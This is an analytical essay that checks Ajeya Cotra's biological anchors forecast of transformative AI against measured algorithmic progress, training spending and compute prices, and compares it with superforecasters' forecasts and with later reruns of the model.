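Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* and objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". Developers moved from raw web pages to text they filter heavily or generate with other models, and Ho notes that the leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data.

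In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured how much model design and training data each contributed to progress. For model design, they compared GPT-2 (2019) with OLMo-2, a recent open model. For data, they compared about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit with a modern filtered scrape of the web. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

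With data held fixed, progress looks close to what Cotra forecast. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) puts it at about 1.6-fold a year for a fixed model size and fixed data. A calculation by Byrnes gives a similar result. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain 6-fold of this, better learning algorithms 5-fold, engineering optimisations 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold, though these are guesses he chose to fit the total. Excluding the hardware gains, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Excluding the data gains too, it is 12.5-fold, or 1.4-fold a year, which is Cotra's fastest rate.

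Better data should still count in Cotra's model. Her compute requirement is the amount a developer needs with the methods available in a given year, so it falls if cleaner text lets a model learn the same thing from fewer tokens. Her neural network anchors also include a term for how much data a model must see. But some of the savings come from paying experts to write training examples, which replaces computation with wages, and her spending forecast covers only computation.

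### Did general capability improve more slowly than narrow tasks?

Cotra slowed the measured rates because she expected general capability to improve more slowly than performance on a narrow test. In later measurements, algorithms improved 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold a year on image classification, about 3-fold on text prediction, and about 6-fold on the broad scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Progress was faster on the broader measures, contrary to her expectation, but this is weak evidence because the periods and methods differ.

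Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to how hard the tasks were. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2020, and researchers had already found most of the savings on it, while frontier tasks still left plenty to find. *The Price of Progress* offers some support. The price of reaching the highest scores on a test of difficult science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. However, distillation could produce the same pattern, and these are the costs of running models, not training them. Another, simpler explanation is that developers spent far more on language models after 2020 than anybody had spent on classifying photographs.

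Her worry that vision, language and mathematics would each need their own advances has also held up poorly, at least for work done on a computer. If they did, a single number per model would predict its scores badly. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, one such number explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Those benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and offer little evidence about motor control.

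Part of her argument still holds. Benchmarks are clear targets that researchers can optimise directly, and a developer can train a model to score well on them without making it equally useful. Gains on benchmarks may therefore overstate the gain on a transformative task, as she feared. Ho considers the same possibility but lowers his estimate only slightly because some of the improvement carries over to other work, though nobody has a good measure of how much.

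### When the ceilings are reached

If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, they reach a ceiling of 2 orders of magnitude (100-fold) in log 100 ÷ log 3, or 2 ÷ 0.477 = 4.2 years.

| Ceiling | Anchors | At Cotra's rate | At 1.6-fold a year | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | Lifetime; short horizon | 20 to 23 years | 10 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000-fold | Genome; medium horizon | 20 to 30 years | 15 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
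| 10,000-fold | Long horizon | 27 years | 20 years | 8.4 years | 4 years |
| 100,000-fold | Evolution | 33 years | 24 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |

At 3-fold a year from 2020, algorithmic progress would have reached the smallest ceilings in 2024 and the 1,000-fold ceilings in 2026. It would reach the long-horizon ceiling in 2028 and the evolution ceiling in 2030. Progress does not appear to have stopped in 2024, so either the lower ceilings were too low or 3-fold a year overstates the gain since 2020.

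Epoch AI's review compares GPT-3, from the forecast's year, 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025. The newer model used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Ho converts the difference into a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Over five years, that is 32-fold to about 3,100-fold, so the total could be below every ceiling or above the lowest four. OpenAI may also have trained the newer model partly on the output of larger ones, in which case some of the gain would be catch-up.

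The lifetime anchor is a harder test of the ceilings on algorithmic progress. Its median falls from 1e28 to 1e26 FLOP when algorithms reach their ceiling, and Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP without coming near to transforming the economy. If algorithms have improved 100-fold since 2020, either the lifetime median is too low or much of the gain doesn't carry over to a transformative task.

Anyone who puts a faster rate into the model has to decide whether to keep its ceilings on total savings. With the ceilings in place, a faster rate only brings forward savings that the model would have reached anyway. With the medium-horizon anchor, for example, a rate of 3-fold a year reaches the 1,000-fold limit in 2026 and Cotra's own rate reaches it in 2040, so the two give the same requirement from 2040 on. Removing the ceilings lets the savings grow without limit, which seems no more believable over several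 decades.

### Too slow, by more than any other input

The estimates below are comparable with the errors in spending and price because each is the gain that would have built up over the five years from 2020 to 2025.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest and fastest anchors | 1.22-fold to 1.41-fold | 2.7-fold to 5.7-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 13-fold |
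| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction from 2012 | 2.1-fold | 41-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| *Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
| Ho's best guess in 2026, including post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 100,000-fold |
| MIRI, median catch-up rate | 16-fold | 1 million-fold |

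The five-year gains are calculated from the yearly rates. About 3-fold a year is a reasonable central estimate of the improvement Cotra's model needs, and 2-fold to 5-fold is plausible. The fixed-data estimate leaves out savings that should count, while the catch-up rates include some that shouldn't. Ho, who knows the evidence well, judges the rate to be 10-fold a year, but that would mean a million-fold gain in six years, and he admits that the known changes in algorithms and data may not add up to that.

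If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress for 2025 was 1.6 to 2 orders of magnitude too low. Her forecast of FLOP per dollar was 0.4 orders of magnitude too low, and her forecast of spending was 0.3 too high. Even if algorithms improved only 2-fold a year, her algorithms forecast was at least 0.75 orders of magnitude too low, still the largest error of the three. That error is comparable with the other two only if gains from better data are excluded.

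If Cotra had kept the 16-month halving time instead of adopting a slower rate, she would have forecast a 13-fold gain by 2025, still about 18 times below the central estimate. Her adjustment therefore accounts for only a quarter to a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from basing a forecast about general AI mainly on six image classifiers.

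## Did other forecasters of the same inputs do better?

Some forecasters working in 2022 and 2023 came closer than Cotra on algorithms and the price of computation, but the largest group of them was much further off on spending. These forecasters had two or three more years of data than she did.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, and 89 were experts on topics related to existential risk. They argued in teams, and each team wrote up its reasoning.

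Hadshar matched three of the questions to Cotra's inputs. The organisers had asked:

- how much the largest AI experiment would cost in compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050
- the lowest price, on the same dates, of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor
- how much more efficient training on ImageNet would be by 2024 and 2030 than it was for AlexNet

Between 31 and 32 superforecasters answered each question. Only five or six AI specialists did, too few to analyse separately.

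Hadshar acknowledges that none of these questions exactly matches Cotra's. The price question was about a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra forecast what a large developer would pay for AI computation, allowing for gains from specialised designs and shorter number formats. ImageNet is a much narrower task than any transformative one. Hadshar also had to infer the growth rates from median forecasts for two dates, 2024 and 2050 for spending and price, and 2024 and 2030 for algorithms.

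| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | Outcome | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by end-2024 | about $490 million (Grok 4, 2025) | Cotra |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 in 2025 | 7e17 in 2024 | 4.7e17 to 9.5e17 (GPT-4.5, 2024); 1.0e18 (Grok 4) | Superforecasters |
| Compute of the largest run (product of the rows above) | 4e26 | 2.5e25 | 5e26 (Grok 4) | Cotra |
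| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2.6 years | Cotra |
| Spending doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years | under a year up to 2025; unclear since | Probably Cotra |
| Compute for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (ImageNet) | about 8 months (5 to 12) | Superforecasters |

### Far too low on spending

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Training cost about $40 million on an amortised basis, or $80 million at rental prices. So when the superforecasters submitted their final forecasts on 31 October 2022, the largest run had probably already cost more than the $35 million they forecast for the end of 2024. At rental prices, it had also cost more than $70 million, the median of their 95th-percentile forecasts.

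They could not have known this. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a second comparison by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that GPT-4's cost was still unclear in October 2022. (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation.) But the question also counted unreleased models. Some forecasters noted that the most expensive experiments might not be public. The organisers list this as an argument for lower forecasts, but under the question's rules it was a reason for higher ones. Cotra had used the same point in 2020 to argue that the largest run was bigger than any published one.

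Their later forecasts are harder to excuse. The median forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, and the median of the 95th-percentile forecasts was $250 million. In 2025, Grok 4 cost about twice the higher figure. The 8.4-year doubling time implies that the costliest run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than Grok 4 cost. That doubling time is an average, since going from $35 million to $100 million by 2030 means doubling every four years at first and much more slowly afterwards.

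Several teams thought a shortage of text would hold models back. One of them, which also pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, wrote that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", DeepMind's 2022 language model. In fact, GPT-4 used about eight times the compute of PaLM, the largest published run when the tournament began. Another team noted that the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion if OpenAI's 2018 trend had held, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. This was good evidence against the 2018 trend, but the team went on to conclude that costs had flattened out.

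The experts did a little better, with a median of $60 million for 2024. They had started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, but the discussion led them to lower their forecasts, which made them less accurate. The superforecasters raised theirs slightly.

### Nearer on price and algorithms, with qualifications

In 2023 Hadshar judged that the superforecasters' price forecast was already wrong and that Cotra's revised figure of 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar was bound to prove more accurate. She compared both with Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2e18 for the best chips on the market. An H100 bought for $30,000 would reach that figure only if it ran at its peak 16-bit speed for four years without stopping and the buyer paid for nothing else. Model developers got far fewer FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' 7e17 falls in the middle of the range for GPT-4.5, while Cotra's revised path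 was several times too high.

Some of this was luck. Hadshar attributes most of the gap between the two forecasts to the discount Cotra assumed large companies would get, which turned out smaller than she thought. The superforecasters had no reason to consider this discount, because they were forecasting retail prices. Hadshar also found that some of them used outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that future chips would cost more than current ones. The rate of improvement they forecast was clearly too slow, since a 4.1-year halving time means 18% more computation per dollar each year, against a measured 31% to 49%.

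The superforecasters did better on algorithms mostly because they answered a different question from Cotra's. They forecast a halving every 1.6 years, or 19 months, which is close to the 16-month trend that Hernandez and Brown had measured on the same ImageNet task. Cotra started from that trend and then slowed it. When Hadshar applied a similar adjustment to the superforecasters' figure, it lengthened to 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range. One team had noticed that nobody was submitting results to OpenAI's ImageNet efficiency leaderboard, which makes it doubtful that the question could measure progress in the field at all.

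### What their inputs did to the model

When Hadshar ran the model with the superforecasters' medians and Cotra's requirements distribution, its median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The probability that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the probability by 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. Hadshar also ran the model on the ends of the superforecasters' ranges. The median was about 2065 at the optimistic end and after 2100 at the pessimistic end.

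Slow growth in spending caused most of this. With the superforecasters' inputs, the largest affordable run in 2050 would use about 1.3e28 FLOP, which Cotra's path reaches around 2030. Using Hadshar's slower 2.7-year figure for algorithmic progress hardly changed the result, probably because every anchor reaches Cotra's ceiling well before 2090 at either rate.

The superforecasters would not have accepted 2090 as their own forecast. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs. The organisers defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The superforecasters evidently disagreed with much more than Cotra's figures for spending and chips, but the tournament had no question about how much compute a transformative model would need.

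Hadshar's second comparison puts the tournament's forecasts into the Direct Approach, a 2023 model from Epoch AI that resembles Cotra's but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of the brain. The median date was 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2036 with Epoch's, which extrapolated recent trends. Epoch's range for growth in spending, 34% to 91% a year, was below the roughly 140% a year that Cottier and colleagues later measured, but much closer than the superforecasters' 6% to 11%. Its range for algorithmic progress, 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year, contains the central estimate of 3-fold. Epoch had an advantage over the tournament's forecasters because it could use studies published after the tournament closed.

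### Three critics who chose their own inputs

Barnett forecast slower progress in chips, with the price of compute halving every three to four years at best. That means compute per dollar would grow by at most 19% to 26% a year, which is below the measured rate. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* he added that forecasts of anything that depends on hardware, possibly including algorithms, should be similarly conservative, but algorithms have improved faster than even Cotra expected.

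Barnett also objected that Cotra's final probabilities leave out any uncertainty about price, spending and algorithms, and this objection has held up better. The omission mattered, because the algorithms forecast was wrong by well over an order of magnitude after five years. Barnett thought that allowing for this uncertainty, along with slower hardware progress, would make the distribution wider and later. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, and the largest error did turn out to point toward earlier dates.

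Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who has worked with Epoch AI, argued in the opposite direction in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He estimated a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years for algorithms, suggested that Cotra had left out progress in specialised chips and the software that makes them efficient, and expected AI to speed up AI research. His only change that delayed the date was a longer halving time for the price of compute, 2.8 years. His version of the model had a median of about 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052.

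His rate for algorithms was better than Cotra's but still too slow. It implies a 9-fold to 14-fold gain by 2025, while a rate of 3-fold a year would give about 240-fold. He was wrong to forecast slower progress in hardware, as he admitted in December 2023. He had relied on chips' speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which understates the improvement.

Only part of Hobbhahn's earlier date comes from inputs that anyone can check against the record. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computation per second, whereas Cotra's median was ten times the brain's. His assumption lowers the requirement under her neural network anchors by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about four years of growth in effective compute. He gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors as well.

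After comparing Cotra's forecasts with the superforecasters', Hadshar chose her own inputs in early 2023. She had been working with the Forecasting Research Institute since November 2022 and disclosed this as a possible bias, though she sided with Cotra on most inputs. She assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative and central figures, and that spending would double every three years after that. She cut Cotra's halving times for algorithms by 35%, partly because Erdil and Besiroglu had found faster progress in image classification. With her inputs, the model gave a 53% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050, slightly more than with Cotra's.

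| | Cost of largest run, 2025 | FLOP per dollar, 2025 | Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar | Yearly gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | about $490 million | about 1e18 | 31% to 49% | about 3-fold (2 to 5) |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 32% | 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold |
| Barnett, 2022 | – | – | 19% to 26%, or less | – |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | – | – | 28% | 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold |
| Hadshar, 2023 | $650 million | 6e18 | 31% | 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold |

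A dash means that the forecaster's post gives no figure, and the yearly gains are converted from halving times. Hadshar's $650 million was the most accurate spending forecast here, though she made it with only about two years to go. Her forecast of FLOP per dollar was the least accurate, at six times too high, because she extended Epoch's estimate for the best chips. Multiplying her two figures gives 3.9e27 FLOP for the largest run, nearly eight times Grok 4's compute. The same calculation with Cotra's 2020 inputs comes within about 25% of Grok 4's compute.

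### What the mistaken forecasters had in common

Nearly all the forecasters expected a slowdown that didn't happen. The superforecasters thought spending had levelled off, Barnett and Hobbhahn thought chips were improving more slowly, and Cotra, Hadshar and Hobbhahn assumed slower algorithmic progress than researchers had already measured for image classifiers or would soon measure for language models. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra was right in most cases where her contemporaries challenged her assumptions. That is fair for spending and hardware. On algorithms, Hobbhahn correctly assumed faster progress than Cotra did, but his rate was still too low.

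Forecasters also repeatedly used data on something slightly different from what they wanted to know. Measuring chips by their speed in 32-bit arithmetic made them appear to improve more slowly than they did, and relying on published models made the largest training runs look cheaper than they were. The two clear errors in the other direction, Cotra's revised price and Hadshar's, came from assuming that developers pay the best price a buyer could hope for.

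Superforecasters underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about some other technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and the institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, describes superforecasters as too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts.

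Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. But using that rule to forecast AI spending would have required choosing a trend. In 2022, forecasters could have used OpenAI's published trend of tenfold yearly growth in compute, which was far too fast, or published training costs, which had stayed near $10 million for a few years and led the superforecasters to forecast $35 million.

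## What date does the model give with the measured inputs?

With the measured inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2032 if algorithms can keep improving without limit. If her ceilings on algorithmic progress and her cap on spending both hold, the median is about 2045. Her 2020 inputs gave 2052. Most people who have rerun the model, or a later one built on it, got dates between 2028 and 2040. But nearly all of them also lowered the estimate of how much compute a transformative model would need, which nobody has measured.

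### Effective compute in 2025

Cotra's inputs imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4e26 FLOP, with algorithms 2.7 to 5.7 times as efficient as in 2020, for an effective compute of 1.1e27 to 2.3e27 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP, and algorithms that improve threefold a year become 243 times as efficient in five years. Effective compute in mid-2025 was therefore about 1.2e29 FLOP, 50 to 110 times the forecast. Cotra's inputs would not give that much effective compute until 2029 or 2030.

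Almost all of the gap comes from algorithms, the least well measured input. If algorithms improved twofold a year, effective compute in 2025 was 1.6e28 FLOP, or 7 to 15 times the forecast. If they improved fivefold a year, it was 1.6e30 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the forecast.

Cotra expected effective compute to grow 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year after 2025. Astral Codex Ten puts the measured rate at 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in real compute and 3-fold in algorithms. John Crox, whose 2025 recalculation supplied most of those figures, gives about 12-fold. Epoch estimates that real compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, which with 3-fold growth in algorithms would make the rate 15-fold. The calculations below use 3.6 × 3 = 10.8, because the lower figure for real compute allows for some slowing over the next few years.

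Alexander's figure for the forecast is too high. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but 3.6 is also his figure for the measured growth of real compute. He puts their forecast for algorithms at about 30% a year, so real compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year to give a total of 3.6-fold, and Cotra forecast 1.87-fold after 2025. Crox puts the original growth rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold, in line with Cotra's. The 3.6 is probably a slip, or else an average that includes the fast growth Cotra expected before 2025. Either way, it makes the forecast look better than it was, because it implies a threefold gap a year when the true gap is more than fourfold.

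### Which anchors have the largest runs passed?

Each anchor has a median, the amount of compute that would give an even chance of success with 2020 algorithms if that anchor is the right one. Cotra's weights for the anchors, listed in Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, add up to 90%. The other 10% is the probability she gives to every anchor being too low.

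| Anchor | Weight | Median (FLOP) | Passed on Cotra's inputs | Passed on measured inputs, no limits | Passed on measured inputs, with her limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 2027 | by early 2025 | by early 2025 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 2035 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 2042 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 2043 | 2030 | 2038 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 2062 | 2034 | 2053 |
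| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 2077 | 2037 | 2066 |

The dates come from arithmetic. The limits are Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress and her cap on spending, and the column for her own inputs includes both.

The largest training runs have passed only the lifetime median. GPT-4 was well short of it in 2022, and Grok 3 was well beyond it in February 2025. The short-horizon median is still about 80 times the effective compute of Grok 4, and the largest run would reach it in 2027 if growth continued at the measured rate. Even the lifetime result depends on how fast algorithms improved. If they improved only 1.6-fold a year, as the fixed-data estimate suggests, Grok 4's effective compute was 5e27 FLOP, half the lifetime median.

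For the two anchors that require the least compute, effective compute in 2025 was already about where Cotra's path would have put it in 2030. She gave an 8% chance that a transformative training run would be affordable in 2030, so with the measured inputs her model would have given something like 8% for 2025. At that probability, it is not very surprising that the world economy has not yet been transformed.

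The last two dates in the no-limits column are only arithmetic results. Passing the evolution median in 2037 would take a single training run costing about $26 trillion, more than half of annual US economic output.

### One crossing worked through

The medium-horizon median, 3e34 FLOP, is a good example because that anchor has the largest weight. Alexander also considers a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible of Cotra's hypotheses, and says that using only that anchor barely changes the model's estimates.

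The dates depend on the limits in Cotra's template spreadsheet. Her spending cap is based on the GDP of an economy that the spreadsheet assumes will grow 3% a year. The spreadsheet also limits computation to 1e24 FLOP per dollar, which isn't reached by any of the dates here. For each anchor, the user enters a halving time and the maximum improvement by 2100, in orders of magnitude.

The spreadsheet doesn't fully specify how either limit works. It uses the doubling time of spending "at start of period", which suggests that growth slows gradually as spending nears the cap. The calculations here let each input grow at a constant rate until it reaches its limit and then stop, which is simpler and gives somewhat earlier dates. The label for the ceiling is also unclear about whether gains made before 2025 count towards it. These calculations count the room for improvement from 2020, as Cotra's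 text does.

With Cotra's inputs and no limits, the crossing comes t years after the start of 2025, where

4e26 × 1.87^t × 1.41^(t + 5) = 3e34

The first two terms are the compute of the largest run. The third is the algorithmic gain since 2020, so it counts five more years than the others. This gives t = 16.9, or late 2041. But if the compute requirement halves every two years, the algorithmic gain reaches its 1,000-fold ceiling at the start of 2040, and after that progress comes only from higher spending and cheaper chips. The run must then use 3e34 ÷ 1,000 = 3e31 FLOP. Cotra's path reaches that at the start of 2043, at a cost of about $500 billion, which is slightly over the spending cap. Waiting for chips to get cheap enough to stay under the cap adds a few months.

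With the measured inputs and no ceiling, the calculation starts from Grok 4 in mid-2025:

1.2e29 × 10.8^t = 3e34

Here t = 5.2, in the second half of 2030. The training run would use 4e29 FLOP, 800 times as much as Grok 4. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, the run would cost about $70 billion, well below the cap. Algorithms would have improved 75,000-fold since 2020, 75 times the improvement Cotra thought possible for this anchor. If they improve twofold a year instead of threefold, the date moves to late 2032. If they improve fivefold, it moves to late 2028.

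Keeping the ceiling changes the problem. At threefold a year, algorithms use up their 1,000-fold allowance in the autumn of 2026. After that, the largest run has to grow from 5e26 to 3e31 FLOP by spending and chips alone:

5e26 × 3.6^t = 3e31

This takes 8.6 years, until early 2034, or until 2032 if real compute grows fivefold a year. But the run would cost between $1.7 trillion and $3 trillion, while Cotra's cap would be a little under $400 billion. Crox similarly thought real compute could keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, because building data centres for the next generation of models would then cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars each.

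With the cap in place, spending reaches its limit in 2032. After that, the largest run grows only as fast as GDP growth and chip improvements allow, about 44% a year, and the crossing comes in 2038. That date would be 2036 if computation got cheaper at Epoch's fitted rate of 49% a year, and 2040 at Cotra's 32%.

| Inputs corrected | No limits | With the ceiling | With the ceiling and the spending cap |
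|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2041 | 2043 | 2043 |
| Algorithms only | 2032 | 2043 | 2043 |
| Real compute only | 2035 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Both | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |

All of these are arithmetic for the 3e34 FLOP median.

The second row bears on Alexander's main conclusion that correcting the forecast of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's model very close to today's dates. This is true without a ceiling, because the correction moves the crossing by nine years. With the ceiling, the crossing stays where it was, because algorithms would have reached the same limit in 2040 even under Cotra's slower forecast.

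With a 10,000-fold limit on algorithmic gains, the crossing comes in 2032, and a 100,000-fold limit gives almost the same date as no limit. Cotra chose the 1,000-fold limit after little research, and algorithms would be reaching it about now with no sign of stopping, so the early 2030s seem a better estimate from the measured inputs than 2038. This estimate requires algorithmic gains to continue at threefold a year for several more years. It also assumes that those gains don't depend on growth in compute, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues put in doubt.

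### The median for the whole distribution

With the measured inputs and Cotra's limits, the same method gives a median of roughly 2045 for all six anchors together. On her path, the largest training run in 2052, her median year, would use about 4e32 FLOP. Algorithms would have reached nearly all of their ceilings by then, so the new median is roughly the year when somebody could afford a run of that size.

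Only the price of computation still affects that date. Spending has reached its cap and algorithms have reached their ceilings, so further corrections to their growth rates would not change it. The model gives 2042 if computation gets 49% cheaper each year, and 2049 if it gets 32% cheaper.

Without ceilings, the median of Cotra's distribution is about 1e36 FLOP of effective compute. The measured inputs reach that level in about 2032, with spending just short of the cap. If the gradual bending in her spreadsheet slowed her original path, the true median is lower and both dates should be slightly earlier.

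The cap also affects the shape of the forecast. Effective compute could grow nearly 11-fold a year until about 2032, but at most about fourfold a year afterwards, and less if algorithmic progress slows. The model therefore puts most of its near-term probability in the next six years. If the economy is still untransformed in 2033, the remaining probability is spread over a long tail of later dates.

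### Cotra's own revision in 2022

Hadshar records that in August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She gave a probability of about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050. These were her overall views, not a new output of the spreadsheet, but she explained most of the change in terms of the model's parts.

The first reason Cotra listed was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of machine learning researchers would be enough, because those systems would soon produce better ones. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up the field tenfold would get there in one. She expected one field to be easier to automate than all of them, so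 the lower bar reduced both the size of the model she had in mind and the horizon it needed.

She also came to doubt that the first transformative models would need meta-learning, which means training a model on many examples of mastering a new skill from scratch. She had decided that AI could speed up AI research without it. Meta-learning was the main reason for the long horizons in her estimate, because each example would take a long time to complete. She had seen little evidence that such training would take less compute than she thought.

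A third change gave separate weight to the possibility that a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Such a model has an effective horizon of about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor. Compute is proportional to the horizon in her formula, so the median falls from 1e31 to about 3e29 FLOP if nothing else changes. At the measured rates, the largest run would have reached that around the end of 2025. No run of that size is publicly known, but by this estimate the version of the neural network hypothesis that needs the least compute is being tested now.

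Cotra also thought her simple trend lines for spending, chips and algorithms left out a feedback loop in which profitable AI would attract more research money and AI systems would do some of the research. She gave less weight to scaling not having failed in two years, to some benchmark results that came sooner than forecasters expected, and to her tenfold correction to FLOP per dollar, which shifts the date by about two and a half years. Of her reasons, only that correction changed a measured input, and she did not cite a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress.

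Some evidence pointed to a later date. Cotra was surprised that companies had not found more valuable commercial uses for language models. DeepMind's Chinchilla result also showed that training data should grow in proportion to a model's number of parameters, whereas she had assumed it should grow with the 0.8 power of that number. A model of a given size would therefore need more data. A commenter objected that developers could still use the old recipe, so a more efficient one could only make the date earlier. The reply was that Cotra sets the model's size from the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size should have. That explains the direction of her update, but the objection still holds if a smaller model trained on more data could do the same work.

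Another commenter pointed out that her new probabilities rose by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra answered that spending could not keep rising quickly once a single run cost tens of billions of dollars, which she expected in the 2040s or 2050s. On the measured trend, a run would cost that much in about 2029, so any such slowdown in the probabilities would come much earlier.

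### Reruns by other people

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has said from memory that he set each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and got a median of about 2030. With Cotra's own growth rates, effective compute in 2030 is at most about 3e29 FLOP, so his median requirement would have to be no higher than that, at least six orders of magnitude below hers. He probably got the earlier date mostly by lowering the requirement, since nobody had yet measured algorithmic progress in language models.

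Shifting weight between her anchors would not have been enough. In a version of the model with a few other parameters changed, one forum participant put all the weight on the short-horizon anchor and got a median of 2041, ten years earlier than before.

Hobbhahn's best-guess version had a median of about 2036, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 75% chance by 2052. His more aggressive version, which gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 40% and assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 1 to 1.3 years, had a median of 2032. In December 2023 he wrote that he now expected transformative AI even sooner, with a median of 2030 or earlier. In 2022 he had also guessed that building and deploying the model might take up to four years after somebody could afford the training.

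| Rerun | What changed | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | nothing | 2052 |
| Hadshar, superforecasters' inputs | growth inputs only | about 2090 |
| Cotra, 2022 | mostly the requirement | 2040 |
| Hobbhahn, 2022, best guess | requirement, weights and growth | about 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, 2022, aggressive | the same, further | about 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | every parameter | about 2030 |

Hadshar's is the only one of these that left the requirement alone, and it used forecasts and not measurements.

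### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model is the best-known successor to Cotra's. Unlike in her model, spending and research trends respond to what AI can do. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three equations, for the output of goods and services, of hardware research and of software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. As training runs grow, AI takes over a larger share of the tasks, which raises research output and so improves chips and algorithms. Davidson measured the requirement as the effective compute at which AI could do every task in the economy. His best guess was 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, about 300 times Cotra's medium-horizon median after allowing for two years of algorithmic progress.

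Epoch AI programmed the model and, according to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, ran it on 10,000 samples of the inputs. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work was 2045, and the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 3.6 years. With single best-guess inputs, the date for full automation was about 2040, which is the date Crox started from. Alexander gives Davidson's median as 2043, so how far an update moved the date depends on which of these dates is the starting point.

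One of Crox's two changes was to replace Davidson's growth rates with Epoch's, under which real compute grows 4-fold to 5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold each year. This change alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

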